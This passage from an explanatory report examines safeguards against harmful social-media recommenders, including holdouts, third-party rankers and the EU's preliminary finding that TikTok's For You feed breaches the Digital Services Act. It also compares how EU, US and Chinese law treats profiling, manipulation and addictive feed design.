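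Real users can also give researchers copies of their feeds. Gauthier and colleagues paid 784 people to run an extension that saved the first 100 posts under each of X's two settings, so they could see what the algorithm promotes. They worked independently of X, but for most participants they had to trust that people had stayed on the assigned feed. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without telling them. Guess and colleagues could assign feeds directly because Meta cooperated, but a study like that requires the company's consent.

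Companies can learn most from a long holdout, in which a random group of users keeps the old version for months. Launch tests typically last one or two weeks, too short to show a slow change in what people want. A holdout of 6 to 12 months could show it, but only if the company measures more than engagement. If the new version has made people compulsive users, they will use the app more, which would look like success if the company measured only engagement. The company could also offer both groups the same varied set of videos and see whether they choose differently, or ask users whether they are happy with how their viewing has changed.

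Outsiders rarely see the results. Much of the public evidence about Facebook's holdouts comes from leaked documents.

### Letting someone else do the ranking

A platform could also host the posts and let users choose who ranks them. Maya might pick a service run by a sports club, a newspaper or a university. Bluesky, a rival to X, lets people create their own feeds, and one of the Mastodon users said this made its algorithm less irritating than Twitter's.

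The Prosocial Ranking Challenge showed that an outside service can rerank feeds on three large platforms for thousands of people at once. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to the technique. But the service mostly works with posts the platform has already selected, and it can't do much inside a phone app unless the platform allows it.

A third-party ranker also has to see what its users see. The researchers' extension recorded 196 million items with people's consent, but a commercial service holding such records would face the same temptations as the platform. Choosing a ranker takes effort, so most people would probably stay with the default. They may still benefit from having the choice if enough others leave the default to put pressure on the platform.

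### Matching safeguards to problems

The table includes one safeguard with only simulations behind it, training penalties on preference shifts.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction surveys in the ranking | Wrong goal | The company may know what people value and still promote something else |
| Quality and cross-group signals | Wrong goal | Who defines quality, and what happens to minority interests |
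| Dismiss buttons and topic lists | Wrong profile | Most people never use them |
| Editable profiles | Wrong profile | Whether an edit reaches the ranking |
| Limits on who may use an inference | Hidden motive | Whether the company keeps to them |
| Outside audits | Hidden motive | What the system does after the audit ends |
| Training penalties on preference shifts | Shifted preferences | Which changes count as harmful |
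| Long holdouts | Shifted preferences | Whether the company looks beyond engagement and publishes what it finds |
| Chronological feeds | No exit | Accounts followed because of the algorithm, and the loss of discovery |
| Independent ranking services | No exit, wrong goal | The new service's own motives |

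## What does the law forbid or require?

A company can drop any of these safeguards unless a law requires them. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, announced its preliminary view that TikTok's For You feed breaks the Digital Services Act. The Act sets duties for online platforms, with extra duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

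### The case against TikTok

The complaint is that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, this "rabbit hole effect" can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, which is almost exactly what happened to Priya.

Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They analysed about 20,000 of them with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that they knew of no similar case elsewhere.

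The Digital Services Act has no rule against rabbit holes as such. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to mental wellbeing that arise from their recommenders. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. In the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok did neither properly.

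TikTok's 2025 risk assessment suggests why. Its main safeguard, called dispersion, is supposed to break up runs of similar videos that are acceptable individually but could be harmful in large numbers. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the company gave this problem a single risk rating with others, such as long sessions and social comparison, of medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cited how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so the removals can't show whether Priya still gets a fifth diet video in a row. The company also measured its user controls by how many people used them, not by how their feeds changed.

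The Commission thinks these measures don't work. Officials told reporters that dispersion is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly.

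TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". The company can now inspect the evidence and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission (2026) still listed the finding as preliminary on 30 November.

The Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, so outsiders can't yet judge how weak dispersion is. TikTok may have better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that when the company introduced changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, it withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. Comparing that group with other users could show whether the changes worked. The control group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and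 suicide.

The Commission had already issued two other preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In February it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). TikTok called this "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission found that TikTok was failing to protect minors' privacy, partly because children aged 13 to 15 could easily make their accounts public (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*).

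Other companies face similar cases. Also in July, the Commission told Meta to change Facebook and Instagram features it considered addictive (Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026)). But enforcement is slow. The German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts five preliminary findings against TikTok since the proceedings began and complains that none has had far-reaching consequences for the company (*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026)).

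### One lonely evening under three laws

The TikTok case concerns risks to the public at large. The law works differently for a single user such as Owen, whose app infers that he is lonely. Late in the evening, the app shows him a pottery class because the studio has paid for it, but labels the class "Picked for you".

The clearest offence under the Digital Services Act is failing to label an advertisement. A platform has to mark each advertisement as one, name whoever paid for it and give the main reasons why this person is seeing it. It also has to explain in its terms and conditions which criteria matter most in its ranking, and the largest platforms have to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Owen might learn from a list of criteria that the app considers the time of day, but he wouldn't learn that it has inferred that he is lonely.

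These duties may increasingly apply to chatbots. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so OpenAI would have to assess systemic risks as TikTok does.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, covers the inference itself. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their health, interests or behaviour. Inferring Owen's interest in ceramics, his shyness and his loneliness falls within that definition. The app needs a legal basis for the profiling and has to tell him about it. If he objects to profiling for direct marketing, the app has to stop profiling him for that purpose.

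Some kinds of data get stronger protection, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers information from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a prediction that Owen is depressed would be health data, and the app would normally need his explicit consent to use it. Loneliness isn't an illness, and it isn't on the list. The Big Five traits aren't on the list either, so an ordinary personality score gets only the general protection unless it amounts to a statement about someone's mental health.

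The app may also have no record containing the word "lonely". Its ranking model might have learned only that advertisements for evening classes do well with people who scroll in a certain way at 11 p.m. The advertisements would then reach lonely people even though nobody had labelled them as lonely. Owen has a right to see his data and correct errors in it, but he couldn't recognise an error in a string of numbers.

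The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation as such. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

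Owen's evening at the pottery wheel almost certainly falls below that threshold. The process harmed him, but the outcome did him little or no harm, and the Act covers only harm from the outcome. The ban on exploiting vulnerability also doesn't necessarily cover loneliness, according to the Commission's guidelines on the Act, because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it may still count as manipulation. If the app had drawn Owen into a game on which he spent his savings, a regulator would have a much stronger case.

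Priya's case could meet the threshold, since an eating disorder is a significant harm. Both bans cover systems that distort behaviour, whether or not they were designed to, so the company couldn't fully defend itself by showing that nobody there chose diet videos. But a regulator would still have to show that the recommender exploited her age or that its methods were manipulative, and philosophers disagree about the second point.

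The EU's Digital Markets Act also restricts how a few dominant platforms rank their own products against rivals'. Franck and Peitz note that it constrains the design of recommenders without regulating their power over users' choices as such. The Act might matter to Owen if the app owned the studio. Existing law deals much better with the hidden payment than with the use of his mood.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

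On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, so the law is not in force. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the proposal would forbid every business with an online interface, not just platforms, from designing that interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

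The proposal would also widen the legal test for a vulnerable consumer, which now refers to infirmity, age or credulity, to include any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that circumstances can make someone vulnerable. A recent bereavement might well qualify, but one lonely evening probably wouldn't, even though an app can detect and use such passing states. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, makes this criticism on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights, citing loneliness, exhaustion and money worries.

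The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal omits it. The proposal bans advertising based on profiling only when the business is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or when the advertising uses specially protected data. The pottery studio might therefore still be able to advertise to Owen at the same moment, as long as the advertisement was honestly labelled and the broader rule against manipulation didn't apply.

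A separate proposed rule would cover autoplay. A service would have to let people switch off any feature that it designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. This matters because consumer law has mostly dealt with purchases, and Maya buys nothing when an app keeps her watching past midnight.

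A companion proposal from September, the KIDS Act, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend things to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. Its effect would depend largely on how courts read "solely". In the earlier example, which combines engagement with predicted satisfaction, a platform that gave satisfaction a weight of 0.05 would no longer rely on engagement alone, but the angry clip would still rank first, with a score of 0.31 against 0.28 for the shoe review.

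### Who has to flip the switch?

Governments elsewhere have also given people ways to avoid personalised feeds. The rules differ most in what happens if nobody does anything:

| Law | Status | What it offers | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Recommendations without profiling on the largest platforms | The user |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | An off switch for features that encourage compulsive use | The user |
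| Australia's "my feed, my way" | Proposed in 2026 | A feed of friends, family and followed pages | The user |
| California and New York laws on minors' feeds | Passed in 2024 | No personalised feed for minors | A parent, to allow one |
| China's rules on recommendation algorithms | In force since March 2022 | Recommendations that don't use personal characteristics, or none at all | The user |

China's rules are the broadest of these. They forbid algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending, and they let users delete the labels a service has attached to them, which goes further than the EU's off switches. But the rules also bring the state's aims into recommendations. Services must promote "mainstream values", and those that could sway public opinion must register their algorithms with the government.

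Few people are likely to use a switch that is off by default. eNCA cites a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would turn off personalised recommendations if they could. Even fewer may actually do it, because finding the setting takes more effort than answering a survey question, and under 1% of people used Meta's option to hide like counts.

The Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default for everybody. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She replies that in the Commission's own consultation, 58% of people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, so it doesn't measure public opinion. Her stronger objection is that companies made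 cookie consent so tedious that people came to resent the banners, then used that resentment to argue for weaker privacy law. They could do the same with a screen of switches for autoplay, streaks and scrolling.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, reviewed the evidence on how well such measures work, including its gaps and disputed points, in *Addictive online design* (2026). Two examples suggest that the details of a tool matter a great deal. The daily limits that reduced app use in Allcott and colleagues' experiment had a built-in delay, so people couldn't remove them on impulse. TikTok's screen-time tools also aim to limit use, but people can dismiss the reminder, as TechCentral.ie's *European Commission finds TikTok contravened Digital Services Act* notes. Either tool might satisfy a law that required "screen-time controls".

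### Is a feed speech?

In the United States, companies have challenged such laws under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. They argue that choosing which posts to show is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of front page. In 2024 the Supreme Court accepted much of this argument for feeds that apply a platform's own standards for promoting or removing posts. It expressly left open whether the argument also covers algorithms that respond only to how users behave.

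Under that distinction, a feed ranked purely by engagement has the weakest claim to be speech. If a company's software shows Priya diet videos only because she watches them, it's hard to say what message the company is expressing. A company could strengthen its claim by adding editorial judgments, such as ranking clickbait lower, so the feeds with the most legal protection might also be better feeds.

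The trade group NetChoice, whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court mostly ruled against NetChoice, leaving the restriction on minors' feeds in place but blocking a rule about hiding the number of likes. The court reasoned that whether a feed is speech depends on how its algorithm works, so it could not strike down the restriction for every platform. Individual companies can still challenge the restriction as it applies to their own feeds.

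A company that successfully argues that its recommendations are its own speech may lose the protection of Section 230, a federal law that mostly shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In 2024 an appeals court considered a case in which TikTok had recommended a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl, who died after attempting it. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect the company from her family's claim.

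Lawsuits over harm have gone further than legislation in one respect, because they can cover a product's whole design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube, and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. Her case covered features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as well as recommendations, so the verdict doesn't establish what a recommender may do. TikTok has reached a settlement in Alabama, but EU officials told reporters that it doesn't address the recommender as deeply as their own case does.

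### Vague standards and lost discoveries

The Digital Services Act (DSA) does not use the term "addictive design". *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU texts to use the term in provisions that would be binding. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (DSA Observatory, 2026) acknowledges that the term has no precise definition and suggests that it describes how a whole service fits together rather than any single feature.

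ITIF (2026), an American think tank on technology policy, considers the category made up. It argues that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that defining them by "compulsive" or "excessive" use could make any engaging medium count as addictive, including books and television. The first point is fair, but the law doesn't need a diagnosis. Allcott and colleagues' participants were willing to pay for limits on their own use, which is evidence of a problem whether or not doctors call it addiction. The objection about books is stronger, but a legislator could answer it with the test of whether people would choose a feature in advance. People would usually choose a gripping book, but often wouldn't choose autoplay.

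One problem in the TikTok case is that the Digital Services Act doesn't specify how many similar videos in a row are too many. TikTok doesn't either, and says only that it adjusts its "risk tolerance" as new information arrives. A fixed number would be easier to enforce but also easier to get round, for example by inserting an unrelated video after every fourth diet video. A general duty can cover such tricks, but it leaves companies unsure what would satisfy the Commission.

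The change the Commission wants most could also make discovery harder. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, it would depend on what people say they want, and Maya can't ask for lake swimming before it has occurred to her. Exploration depends on people's reactions to unfamiliar items, and on a video app the usual reaction is to keep watching or swipe away. Likes and "more of this" buttons could replace some of that information, though few people press them. A narrower rule could forbid the use of viewing time for subjects such as weight loss and self-harm, or for users under 18, while still letting the app use it to test whether Maya likes lakes. If the rule were based on subjects, someone would have to decide which ones to include.
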